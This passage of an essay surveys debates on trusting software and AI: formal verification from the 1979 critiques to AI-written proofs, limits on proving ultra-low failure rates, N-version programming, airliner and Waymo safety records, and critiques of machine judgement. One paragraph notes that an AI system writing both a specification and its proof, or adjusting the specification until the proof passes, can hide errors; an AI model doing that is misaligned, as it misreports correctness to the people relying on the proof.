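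Other replies dealt with the argument itself. William Bevier and two colleagues noted that engineers can extend a proof from the program down to the processor's instructions and then its circuits, until they have to trust only the physics of individual components. They argued that anyone who still objects must also object to using mathematics in physics. Barwise agreed, and compared proofs of programs with the rest of applied mathematics, which never gives certainty about the world but can justify strong confidence. He thought both sides often confused a mathematical model with the thing it models. He added that computers are easier to model than most physical objects because people build them and know how they work.

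Fetzer's argument holds in a narrower form: it rules out certainty, and hardware does sometimes behave unexpectedly. In 2014, researchers showed that repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can change the data in neighbouring rows, an effect that ordinary proofs about programs do not account for. But the same reasoning rules out certainty about bridges, and it gives no estimate of how often a proved program would fail.

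### The moon over Greenland

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, worried about a larger gap. His 1985 essay *The Limits of Correctness* opens with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning radar station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had picked up echoes from the rising moon, which its designers had not considered.

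The program may have contained no errors. Suppose its specification required it to report an attack whenever strong echoes came from objects rising above the horizon. A proof that the program met this specification would have guaranteed that it reported the rising moon as an attack.

Smith argues that every program depends on a model, a simplified description of the part of the world it deals with. A proof can show that the program meets its specification, but not that the model fits the world. Because the specification comes from the same model, the program and the specification can both be wrong together. De Millo and colleagues had noticed a related difficulty. Someone must turn an informal wish into a formal specification, and that step can't itself be formal.

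Barwise accepted this objection and thought it more serious than Fetzer's. He distinguished the correctness of a program from the correctness of a whole computer system, which includes its surroundings and its users. A complete model of a user might have to include her beliefs about the program, her goals in using it and her skill with a mouse. Compared with that, he wrote, modelling the solar system was "a piece of cake". He expected the worst trouble in air traffic control and SDI, where an unforeseen situation could be disastrous.

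Smith's argument holds, and it supports Parnas's. Engineers can often test a model against the world, but they cannot test a model of a nuclear attack, so a proof based on one could not have replaced the tests that SDI lacked.

### Trusting the translator

Most programmers write in a language such as C, and a program called a compiler translates their text into instructions for the machine. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, pointed out in a lecture published in 1984 that someone could tamper with a compiler to make it add a hidden weakness to the programs it translated. The compiler could also pass this change on to new versions of itself, leaving no trace in the text that programmers read. Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they did not write entirely themselves, and that no amount of checking the text would help.

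David A. Wheeler developed an answer in a 2005 paper and a 2009 doctoral thesis. The tester translates the suspect compiler's text with a second compiler from an unrelated source, then uses the resulting compiler to translate the same text again. If nobody has tampered with either original compiler, the final result should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. Unless an attacker has planted the same alteration in both, a match shows that the suspect compiler corresponds to its text, which people can then inspect. Thompson's conclusion therefore holds in a narrower form. People can trust code that others wrote, but they still have to trust something they have not checked, such as the independence of two compilers.

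Another solution is to prove facts directly about the compiled machine instructions. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents such a proof for a complete program running under Linux on the type of processor found in most PCs. The method works for any programming language, and an error in the compiler can't invalidate the proof.

### Twenty years of work for 8,700 lines

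When De Millo and colleagues wrote, nobody had verified a working system. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), one of the first large successes was CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and his colleagues developed from 2005. They proved that the instructions it produces behave as the original program requires.

In 2011, independent researchers at the University of Utah published tests of CompCert and other compilers on huge numbers of randomly generated programs. They found more than 300 errors across the compilers, but about six years of computer time spent on CompCert turned up no wrong translations in the parts that the proof covered. One of the few errors they did find in CompCert arose because its description of a processor left out a limit on the size of a number. These results are strong evidence that a proof can reduce errors even if few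 people read it, and they fit Smith's argument that the remaining errors will lie in the model.

The second landmark was seL4, an operating system kernel (the system's innermost part) that an Australian team finished verifying in 2009. It had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took 200,000 lines and 20 person-years, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and a few hundred lines of hand-written machine-level code were correct. A later proof removed the assumption about the compiler for one family of processors. Engineers have since used seL4 in an unmanned helicopter.

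CompCert and seL4 refuted the claim that real systems could not be verified, but verification might still always be too expensive. At seL4's rate, verifying 10 million lines of SDI software would have taken about 23,000 person-years. In his 1996 paper *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare himself gave much of the credit to testing, careful management and good engineering habits, which was close to what De Millo and colleagues had recommended.

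### What Claude proved in 2026

In October 2026 the cost objection also lost most of its force. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project in which its model Claude wrote proofs about 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic worked on the project with Theorem, a formal verification company.

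The project began with existing fuzz tests. Programmers fuzz a library by feeding it huge numbers of random inputs through a small test program, or entry point, and waiting for a crash. Claude converted these tests into specifications that covered all inputs below 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no computer could try them all. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that each test program ends normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

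A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), gives the total length as about 180 million lines. It also reports that Claude found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. The figures for CompCert come from Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

| Program | Size of program | Size of proof | Ratio |
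|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined example from 1979 | 300 lines | 20,000 lines | 67 to 1 |
| CompCert | Not given | Not given | 8 to 1 |
| seL4 | 8,700 lines | 200,000 lines | 23 to 1 |
| Test program in Claude's project | 18,000 machine instructions | 600,000 lines | 33 to 1 |

The last ratio counts machine instructions, and a line of C usually becomes several of them, so it is not directly comparable with the others. Even so, De Millo and colleagues guessed the length of such proofs about right. They were also right that nobody would read them. Claude's proofs would take nearly six years to read at one line a second without stopping. But they were wrong to assume that a proof is worthless unless people read it.

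The same thing happened in pure mathematics. De Millo and colleagues quoted an estimate that a formal proof of one conjecture would fill about 2,000 pages, and that a derivation from first principles would be almost inconceivably long. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof of 13 million lines, or about 260,000 pages at 50 lines to a page, which Claude wrote in 11 days. De Millo and colleagues' predictions that nobody could verify a real system, and that no automatic verifier would ever approve one, have not held up.

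### Programs that never crash and are still wrong

Claude's proofs cover only the code that the 239 entry points reach, running as a single thread (one sequence of instructions at a time). They hold only if the models of the RISC-V processor and of Linux are accurate. Most phones and PCs use other processors.

A more important limit is that a program proved never to crash can still give the wrong answer. For example, a library could return 1 January 1970 for every date it read without ever crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with errors of this kind, in which software breaks the unwritten rules about how it should work. These errors rarely cause the failures that automatic tools detect.

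People can prove much more about a program when somebody has written down what it should do. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format meets the published standard. *AlphaProof Code*, a Google DeepMind project (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), was even more ambitious. Its AI agents proved security properties of the messaging app Signal that users care about, such as forward secrecy, which means that a thief who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. The proofs apply to the unaltered machine code of Signal's own library. They don't cover threats outside the model, such as someone reading messages over the user's shoulder.

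The programming language Python has no full specification. Its manual covers normal use, but in unusual cases the only authority is the behaviour of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, therefore had AI agents copy CPython's functions line by line into a formal language, test the copies against the original and prove facts about them. By November 2026, 4,071 functions, about 16% of the whole, had passed review. The work had also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for errors that could crash Python or corrupt its memory. Precise reasoning clearly helps to find mistakes, but nobody could prove that CPython as a whole does what Python requires, because in unusual cases CPython's own behaviour defines what Python requires.

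### Who reads the specification?

Now that proofs are easy to produce, specifications are the scarce part. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an engineer at Anthropic who gave Claude a couple of short prompts and received 16 fixes for real errors in one of the company's programs. Claude had translated the code into a formal language and reasoned about it. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but they point out that it does not establish that the code is correct.

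De Millo and colleagues explained in 1979 that agreement between a program and its specification is good evidence that the program is correct only if people derived the two independently. If the same AI system writes both, or adjusts the specification until the proof succeeds, the same misunderstanding can end up in both, and the proof checker will accept the result.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software". He prefers to name the properties that somebody has proved about a program. He notes that proofs about machine code still depend on large models of the processor and the operating system, and that even CompCert and seL4 had bugs. People could trust the specifications of those two systems because experts had reviewed them at length and built other systems on them.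 Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, far more than the few experts can review. He also doubts that software close to its users, such as a screen layout, has any single definition of correctness. (Proposals to prove AI systems safe face the same difficulty, because somebody would have to define "safe".)

The social process that De Millo and colleagues described is therefore still necessary, but for checking the specifications rather than the proof. Nobody needs to read the 6.5 million lines of proof in the Signal project. But the proof depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that the checker accepts without proof, and an error there could make the proof worthless. That is about three times the length of seL4's C code, and only people who understand what Signal is for can judge whether it describes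 the right thing.

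## Can a very low failure rate ever be demonstrated?

A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not how often the whole system will fail in use. Aviation regulators want a figure for this, and their limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. That limit is not excessive, even though a single airliner flies perhaps 100,000 hours in its life. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

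Littlewood and Strigini argued that nobody could show that complex software met this requirement until people had used it for a very long time. Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Both pairs, like Parnas, were arguing about what people could know, and neither claimed that such reliable software could not exist. Their argument, unlike his, depends on arithmetic rather than on the peculiarities of one project.

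### Three billion hours without a failure

If a system fails at a constant average rate of r times an hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn reaches 3. After n hours without a failure, its owner can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 3/n per hour, because a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of running that long without failing.

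To show a rate of one failure per billion hours, engineers therefore need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. The same formula gives much more manageable test times for jobs that can tolerate a higher failure rate.

| Requirement | Failure-free use needed | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|
| A lift stops badly at most once in 10,000 trips | 30,000 trips | 60 days at 500 trips a day |
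| A car is involved in at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour |
| An aircraft system fails catastrophically at most once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying day and night |

These are the best cases, in which the system never fails during the test. If it fails once, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and if it fails twice, the 3 becomes 6.3. The calculation also assumes that the test resembles real use and that nobody changes the program.

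### Attempts to shorten the test

Computers can run some tests much faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system handled only one input a day, and each test took a tenth of a second, engineers could test it to the aircraft standard in about 16 months. But flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so running each test in a tenth of a second saves no time.

Cheaper computers have since made much longer simulated tests possible, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledged in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their paper. They added that the main doubt is then whether the simulator is realistic and the program that checks the results is correct. They also denied ever setting a fixed limit on what testing could show, since the limit depends on the system. Ashmore (2014), of the British defence laboratory Dstl, similarly argues in *The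 Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

Another way to save time is to extrapolate. Programs usually improve as programmers find and repair faults, and a reliability growth model predicts the current failure rate by fitting a curve to that improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on a small program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs after one repair to 0.08% after six. According to the curve, the program would reach the aircraft standard after 23 repairs. But the 23rd fault would cause a failure so rarely that finding it would take hundreds of thousands of years.

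This happens because testers find the common faults first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Finding one of these faults takes a great deal of testing, and removing it barely improves the program.

A more promising objection is that nobody judges a system by its tests alone. Engineers may have good reasons to trust it before the first test, such as a simple design or a team with an excellent record. Bayesian statistics gives a rule for combining this prior belief with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini used it to show how heavily the conclusion depends on the prior belief. Suppose that a customer wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, and that it has passed a test of 1,000 hours. In their examples, the customer reaches even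 odds only if he already gave the system a 46% to 50% chance of lasting that long before the test, so the test hardly changes his mind.

The team's record does not justify so much confidence either. If its last ten systems all met the requirement and we know nothing else, the chance that the next one will is 11/12, or about 92%. That leaves about an 8% chance that the system falls short, by an unknown amount.

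However, prior belief about whether a program is perfect can help. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini recommended asking how likely a program is to contain no faults, because careful design and proof are evidence of that and not of any particular failure rate. If engineers had good grounds for 90% confidence that a program contained no dangerous fault, the chance of a catastrophic failure in the whole fleet over 30 years would be at most 10%, about the same as the billion-hour requirement allows. This is the best reply to the argument, because it denies the premise that only a long run without failures could justify confidence. But there would still be a 10% chance that the program had a dangerous fault, in which case it might fail often, and a proof supports the 90% only to the extent that its specification is right. Littlewood and Strigini also complained that nobody had collected figures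 on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

### Would three programs be safer than one?

Engineers had hoped to build very reliable software from less reliable parts. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and the computer runs every version and uses the majority answer. Suppose each of three versions gets one input in a million wrong. If the versions fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same input is about 3 × (1/1,000,000)², or three in a trillion. Testers could check each version's failure rate in a reasonable time and then calculate the rate for the combined system.

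In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a small program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

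The versions rarely failed. Six never did, and on average a version failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 127 would be expected if the versions failed independently, according to the blog Shape of Code in *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. The students had made some of the same mistakes. For example, more than one forgot that when three points lie on a straight line, the point chosen as the corner of the angle can be either between the other two or at one end.

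Algirdas Avizienis, the leading advocate of the method, and his former students objected that the experiment was small, that the programming had been casual and that 200 tests were too few. They wrote that their own experiment, with six versions in six languages, had found very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and that their critics had published no test of whether failures coincided. The critics' specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. A NASA team that included one of the critics then studied 20 new versions and confirmed that failures were not independent.

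Knight and Leveson had the stronger case in this dispute, but they did not show that voting is useless. Their reply gives an average failure rate of 700 in a million for single versions and 40 in a million for groups of three. Voting thus cut the failure rate by a factor of about 17, which is well worth having. If the versions had failed independently, as the theory assumed, the rate would have been about one in a million.

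AI has removed the main practical objection to the method, that writing a program several times was too expensive. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Of the 48 versions that passed the first tests, 27 never failed in a million inputs, a much better record than the students'. But failures among the others coincided on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently. Many had calculated the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, mostly by outvoting a few bad versions. Voting could not correct a mistake that two of the three shared, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

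In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found much the same on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently.

An experiment can expose joint failures when they are common, but finding none would not have shown that they were rare enough to support the billion-hour claim. Butler and Finelli considered a case in which each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run the system for a century and probably never see a joint failure. They might then assume that the versions fail independently and conclude that the system is hundreds of times safer than it is.

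### What the airliners' record shows

The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first airliner with fully digital fly-by-wire controls, in which the pilot's stick sends signals to computers that move the control surfaces. *Design for Validation* reports that Brian Perry of the British Civil Aviation Authority, which certified the A320, admitted that the authority could not fully verify its software. The certification rules required good engineering practice and documentation instead of a figure for the failure rate, because the people who wrote them had found no method that could produce a trustworthy one. Littlewood and Strigini paraphrased this position as requiring a very low failure rate but accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification" because nobody could prove that rate.

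That decision has turned out well for passengers. The A320 and its close relatives have flown more than 300 million hours, and fly-by-wire airliners have had fewer fatal accidents per flight than the generation before them. But even if software had caused no catastrophe, 300 million hours would support only a claim that the rate of catastrophic software failure is below one per 100 million hours, which is ten times the permitted rate. None of this evidence existed when the A320 began carrying passengers in 1988.

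Whether software has caused a catastrophe depends on the definition of failure. In 1993 an A320 landed at Warsaw in strong wind on a wet runway. Its software delayed some of the braking, as its designers had specified, because one set of wheels was not yet firmly on the ground. The aircraft ran off the runway and two people died. In 2008 the flight computers of a Qantas A330 misread false sensor data and twice pushed the nose down, injuring more than 100 people. Australian investigators found no other case in over 28 million flight hours by that aircraft family. Practical testing would probably not have found a fault that rare.

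The Boeing 737 MAX is a less reassuring case. It is not fully fly-by-wire, but its software could push the nose down when a single sensor gave a false reading. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. One aircraft crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people, after the type had made only about half a million flights. Certification had not revealed that the true failure rate was so far above the target.

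A long operating record also covers software that keeps changing. In November 2025 Airbus told airlines to modify about 6,000 A320-family aircraft, mostly by going back to an earlier version of a program, after an aircraft suddenly pitched down. The company suspected that intense solar radiation had corrupted the aircraft's data.

Littlewood and Strigini's claim still holds. They wrote that even engineers who had achieved such reliability would not know it until after "a very great deal of operational use", and the airlines have supplied that use without yet reaching 3 billion hours. Butler and Finelli went beyond the claim that nobody could show a low failure rate and predicted a high one. They wrote that, without a major change in methods, major disasters were "almost certain to occur with increasing frequency". That prediction has not come true in aviation, although methods did improve.

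### How safe are driverless cars?

About one person dies for every 100 million miles driven on American roads, which is often enough to measure with a large fleet. Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the RAND Corporation, calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a driverless fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than human drivers. They concluded that test drives alone could not settle the question before the cars went on sale.

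The robotaxi company Waymo has now driven that far without anyone at the wheel. Its September 2026 update covered 271 million miles (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*), and the company adds about 50 million every three months (El Español, 2026, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*). Waymo gives a detailed breakdown for the first 220.6 million miles, to March 2026. The figures for human drivers are for the same areas, and both sets of figures count crashes regardless of fault.

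| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | Number of Waymo crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% lower | About 156 |
| An airbag opens | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% lower | About 66 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% lower | About 3 |

Human drivers would have had about 50 crashes with a serious injury or a death over the same distance, so chance cannot explain the difference. The comparison with humans is less certain than the count of Waymo's own crashes. For example, Waymo raised the human rate of injury crashes because, by an official estimate, 32% of them are not reported to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's rate of injury crashes would be about 73% lower than the human rate instead of 82% lower.

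A peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles also found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, examined about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Waymo itself reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures count different crashes, but they show how much the result depends on the comparison chosen.

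Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to meet the RAND test for deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would only just meet the test. The test counts deaths regardless of fault, and at least two people have died in crashes that involved Waymo's cars, both in 2025. In San Francisco, a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Arizona, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo and another vehicle then struck him. With two deaths, the test requires about 580 million miles, which Waymo would reach around the end of 2027 at its present pace, if nobody else died.

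There is very good evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers on the streets where they operate, but the direct evidence about deaths is not yet as strong. The cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). An average per mile can also hide failures that affect many cars at once, as when a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025 and Waymo cars stopped in streets across the city.

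Waymo avoided the obstacle in the RAND calculation by collecting most of its miles while carrying passengers. It began with small fleets and human safety drivers, and expanded as its safety record improved. Littlewood and Strigini had suggested a similar approach in 2011, writing that society could accept a less strict requirement early in a system's life. This is a decision about acceptable risk, and it is easier to defend when a single failure harms only a few people.

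### Where the argument still applies

Judging a system that often makes mistakes doesn't require hundreds of millions of trials. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Radiologists who used AI found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it. In each group, about 1.5% of the women without cancer had a false alarm. Because each group had about 53,000 women, the margin of error on that figure is only about a tenth of a percentage point.

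Even this trial, which was big enough to measure an error rate of one in a hundred very precisely, was too small to settle a 12% difference in a rarer event. Cancers found between screenings affected about 1.6 in 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.8 in 1,000 screened without it, and chance could explain the difference.

The statistical argument therefore has little force against AI that reads scans or answers customers' questions, and it is getting weaker against driverless cars as they accumulate miles. It still applies to the flight controls of a new airliner when it enters service, and to the computer that must shut down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that the design for a new British reactor required its protection system to fail at most once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the figure for a reactor 20 years earlier. By contrast,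 British guidelines of the early 1990s had barred engineers from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater safety had to have a separate backup.

If a system has a safe state, engineers can often make it stop when something may be wrong. On railways around Gothenburg, for example, two separately written programs controlled the signals, and any difference between their outputs turned the lights red. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a national missile shield might face only one real attack. When failures are rare and catastrophic, or a system never gets repeated trials, people will not know the failure rate when they have to decide whether to use it, so they must rely mainly on proofs, simple designs and an understanding of how the system works.

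## Do machines lack common sense and judgement?

Apart from the difficulty of measuring how often a machine will fail, people may distrust it because they think it only follows rules and the job needs judgement. Philosophers have argued this since 1960. Most of them predicted that machines would fail at particular tasks, such as translating a sentence or playing master-level chess. Their record is therefore easier to check than the arguments Parnas, and later Littlewood and Strigini, made about what people could know.

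### A box in a pen

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel worked on machine translation in the 1950s and came to think that its main goal was unattainable. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) gives the example of Little John, who is looking for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that this pen is a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen.

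He argued that a translator must choose the right meaning of each word, that the right meaning sometimes depends on facts about the world, and that nobody can supply a computer with all the facts that people know. He concluded that "no existing or imaginable program" could work out which sense of "pen" the story used, except by a trick that would fail on the next example.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually replied that somebody should give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that this would require a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Anyone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them, and he knew of no serious proposal for making a machine do the same. He also rejected the mathematician Warren Weaver's suggestion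 that a computer could determine a word's meaning from enough of the surrounding words, writing that this works only for intelligent readers. Two years later Bar-Hillel (1962) predicted that fully automatic translation, even of scientific texts, "will never approach that of qualified human translators".

Weaver was closer to the truth. Language models learn by predicting words in enormous amounts of text, and they pick up facts about boxes and pens that no programmer typed in. Current models read "pen" in Bar-Hillel's sentence as a playpen and can explain why. Bar-Hillel was right that translation needs knowledge of the world, but he wrongly assumed that people would have to write that knowledge down for the machine.

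Machines took longer to match people on the quality of whole translations. In 2018 Microsoft researchers reported that their system matched professional translators on Chinese news. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk then asked professionals to compare whole documents instead of single sentences, and the professionals preferred the human translations. Many clients still pay a person to check a machine's translation of a contract. But the international standard for translation services also requires a second person to revise a human translator's work, so checking doesn't show that machines are worse. Bar-Hillel's argument is out of date, but his advice to use a human editor is still sensible where a mistake would be expensive.

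### Experts who do not follow rules

In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, a professor of operations research, described five stages of skill, from novice to expert. Denning's review of the book, *Will Machines Ever Think?* (1986), illustrates the stages with writing. A novice looks up the rules of grammar, whereas an expert has such a distinctive style that she notices when an editor has changed one word.

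*Mindless Machines* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1984) used the example of driving to argue that computer programs would outdo beginners but never experts. A learner counts car lengths to keep a safe distance, while an experienced driver reads the road without thinking about it, because the situation resembles some of the tens of thousands he has already met. The paper argued that programs apply rules to facts, that experts do not, and that no set of rules can capture what experts have learned from so many cases.

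The expert systems of the time, which Parnas also distrusted, fitted this account. One of them, Internist-I, missed 18 of 43 confirmed diagnoses in a trial. Hospital clinicians missed 15, and a committee of medical experts missed 8.

The brothers drew two predictions from this. The narrow one was that "No program using rules extracted from experts will ever surpass those experts". The broad one was that most expertise depends on human qualities "that can never be mimicked by a machine". They took encouragement from the chess master David Levy, who beat the best chess program by four games to none in 1984 and said it would take longer than he had thought for a program to beat a world champion. Another program beat Levy by the same score five years later, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

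The narrow prediction failed in chess, because Deep Blue used knowledge that grandmasters had helped write down. But Deep Blue also examined about 200 million positions a second, which no grandmaster does, so the brothers could still say it lacked a grandmaster's skill. The narrow prediction was more accurate in medicine and business, where expert systems were expensive to maintain and often disappointing. The broad prediction has fared much worse. In 2017 AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any person by playing against itself, and driverless taxis now have fewer injury crashes than human drivers where they operate.

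### The question of neural networks

AlphaZero and the driverless taxis both use neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of millions of connections, so nobody has to write down a theory of driving first. A defender of Dreyfus can reasonably say that AI succeeded by giving up the approach he had attacked. *The Black Knight of AI*, a magazine profile, describes his argument that computers will never think because scientists will never find suitably rigorous rules for thought. That argument rests on an unstated premise that a computer that runs on rules needs rules about the task. A neural network does follow exact rules, but they are rules for multiplying numbers and adjusting connections, not rules about chess or pedestrians.

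The brothers were less hopeful about networks than this defence implies. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and Dreyfus welcomed the method because it did not assume that every subject has a theory, but added that it might be "getting a deserved chance to fail". Their main worry was generalisation, the step from the examples a network was trained on to new ones. Any set of examples fits many patterns, and people agree on the sensible one because they have similar needs, emotions and bodies. The brothers suspected that a network would need to share these to generalise as people do.

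*What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992) illustrates the problem with a story it describes as a legend. In the story, the US Army trained a network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network did very well, but then somebody noticed that the photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so it had learned to recognise shadows. The paper also points out that two networks can agree on every training example and disagree completely on new ones, which leaves little reason to trust either.

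Language models have no bodies and are built very differently from brains, yet they usually generalise from text in ways that people find sensible, which refutes the claim that a network needs a humanlike body to do so. The warning about trust has held up much better. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, reported that networks they had trained with only minor differences, such as their random starting points, could score equally well on standard tests but behave quite differently under new conditions. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

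### Two verdicts on Dreyfus

Hubert Dreyfus had started the dispute in 1965 with *Alchemy and AI*, which compared AI research to alchemy. Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied with *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (Papert, 1968). The reply accused Dreyfus of getting most of his facts wrong and of treating the failure of one method as proof that no method could work. It also reported that a computer had beaten Dreyfus at chess while one of his papers was in press.

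Papert separated three claims that Dreyfus had treated as one: that AI has a limit in principle, that its progress had stalled, and that the limit was close to what programs could already do. He thought the first was either vague or trivial. Dreyfus had argued, for example, that people can respond to an indefinite number of situations while a computer has only a finite number of states. Papert replied that nobody had defined "indefinite" precisely in a way that was both true of people and interesting. He added that a limit would not matter to researchers unless someone could say where it was.

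In a much kinder assessment in 2014, Armstrong and colleagues credited Dreyfus with predicting that the optimism of 1965 would fade. He had seen a pattern in which early success led to grand claims and then to unexpected difficulty. He explained this by pointing to the ambiguity of language, the importance of context and the unconscious work involved in recognising an object. They thought his contemporaries would have been justified in doubting him, because he was an outsider who contradicted the experts. His mistake was to write that "the boundary may be near" and to recommend giving up digital machines in the long run.

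Dreyfus was right that the methods of the 1960s would stall. Papert denied that there was any stagnation, but programs for simplified "microworlds", an approach he helped to lead, never grew into programs that could cope with everyday life. Papert was right, however, to dispute the limit Dreyfus claimed for digital computers. He complained that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, and never asked what a computer with a million times the capacity might do. That objection has grown stronger as computers have gained capacity. The IBM 701 of the early 1950s had 73,728 bits of memory, and a phone with 8 gigabytes has nearly a million times as many.

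Dreyfus's argument stands only as a criticism of handwritten rules. One commenter on *AI prediction case study 2*, an online version of the 2014 assessment, called him a "stopped clock" who answered "never" to every question about AI, and who was therefore bound to be right for as long as a problem stayed hard. This is a good objection to his "never", but it is unfair to his reasons, which identified what would go wrong with programs built from rules. The "never" added only the claim that no other kind of program would do better, and Dreyfus was not consistent about that. He wrote elsewhere that talking to computers in ordinary language was "not in principle impossible", though doubtful with the techniques of the day.

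### The background behind the words

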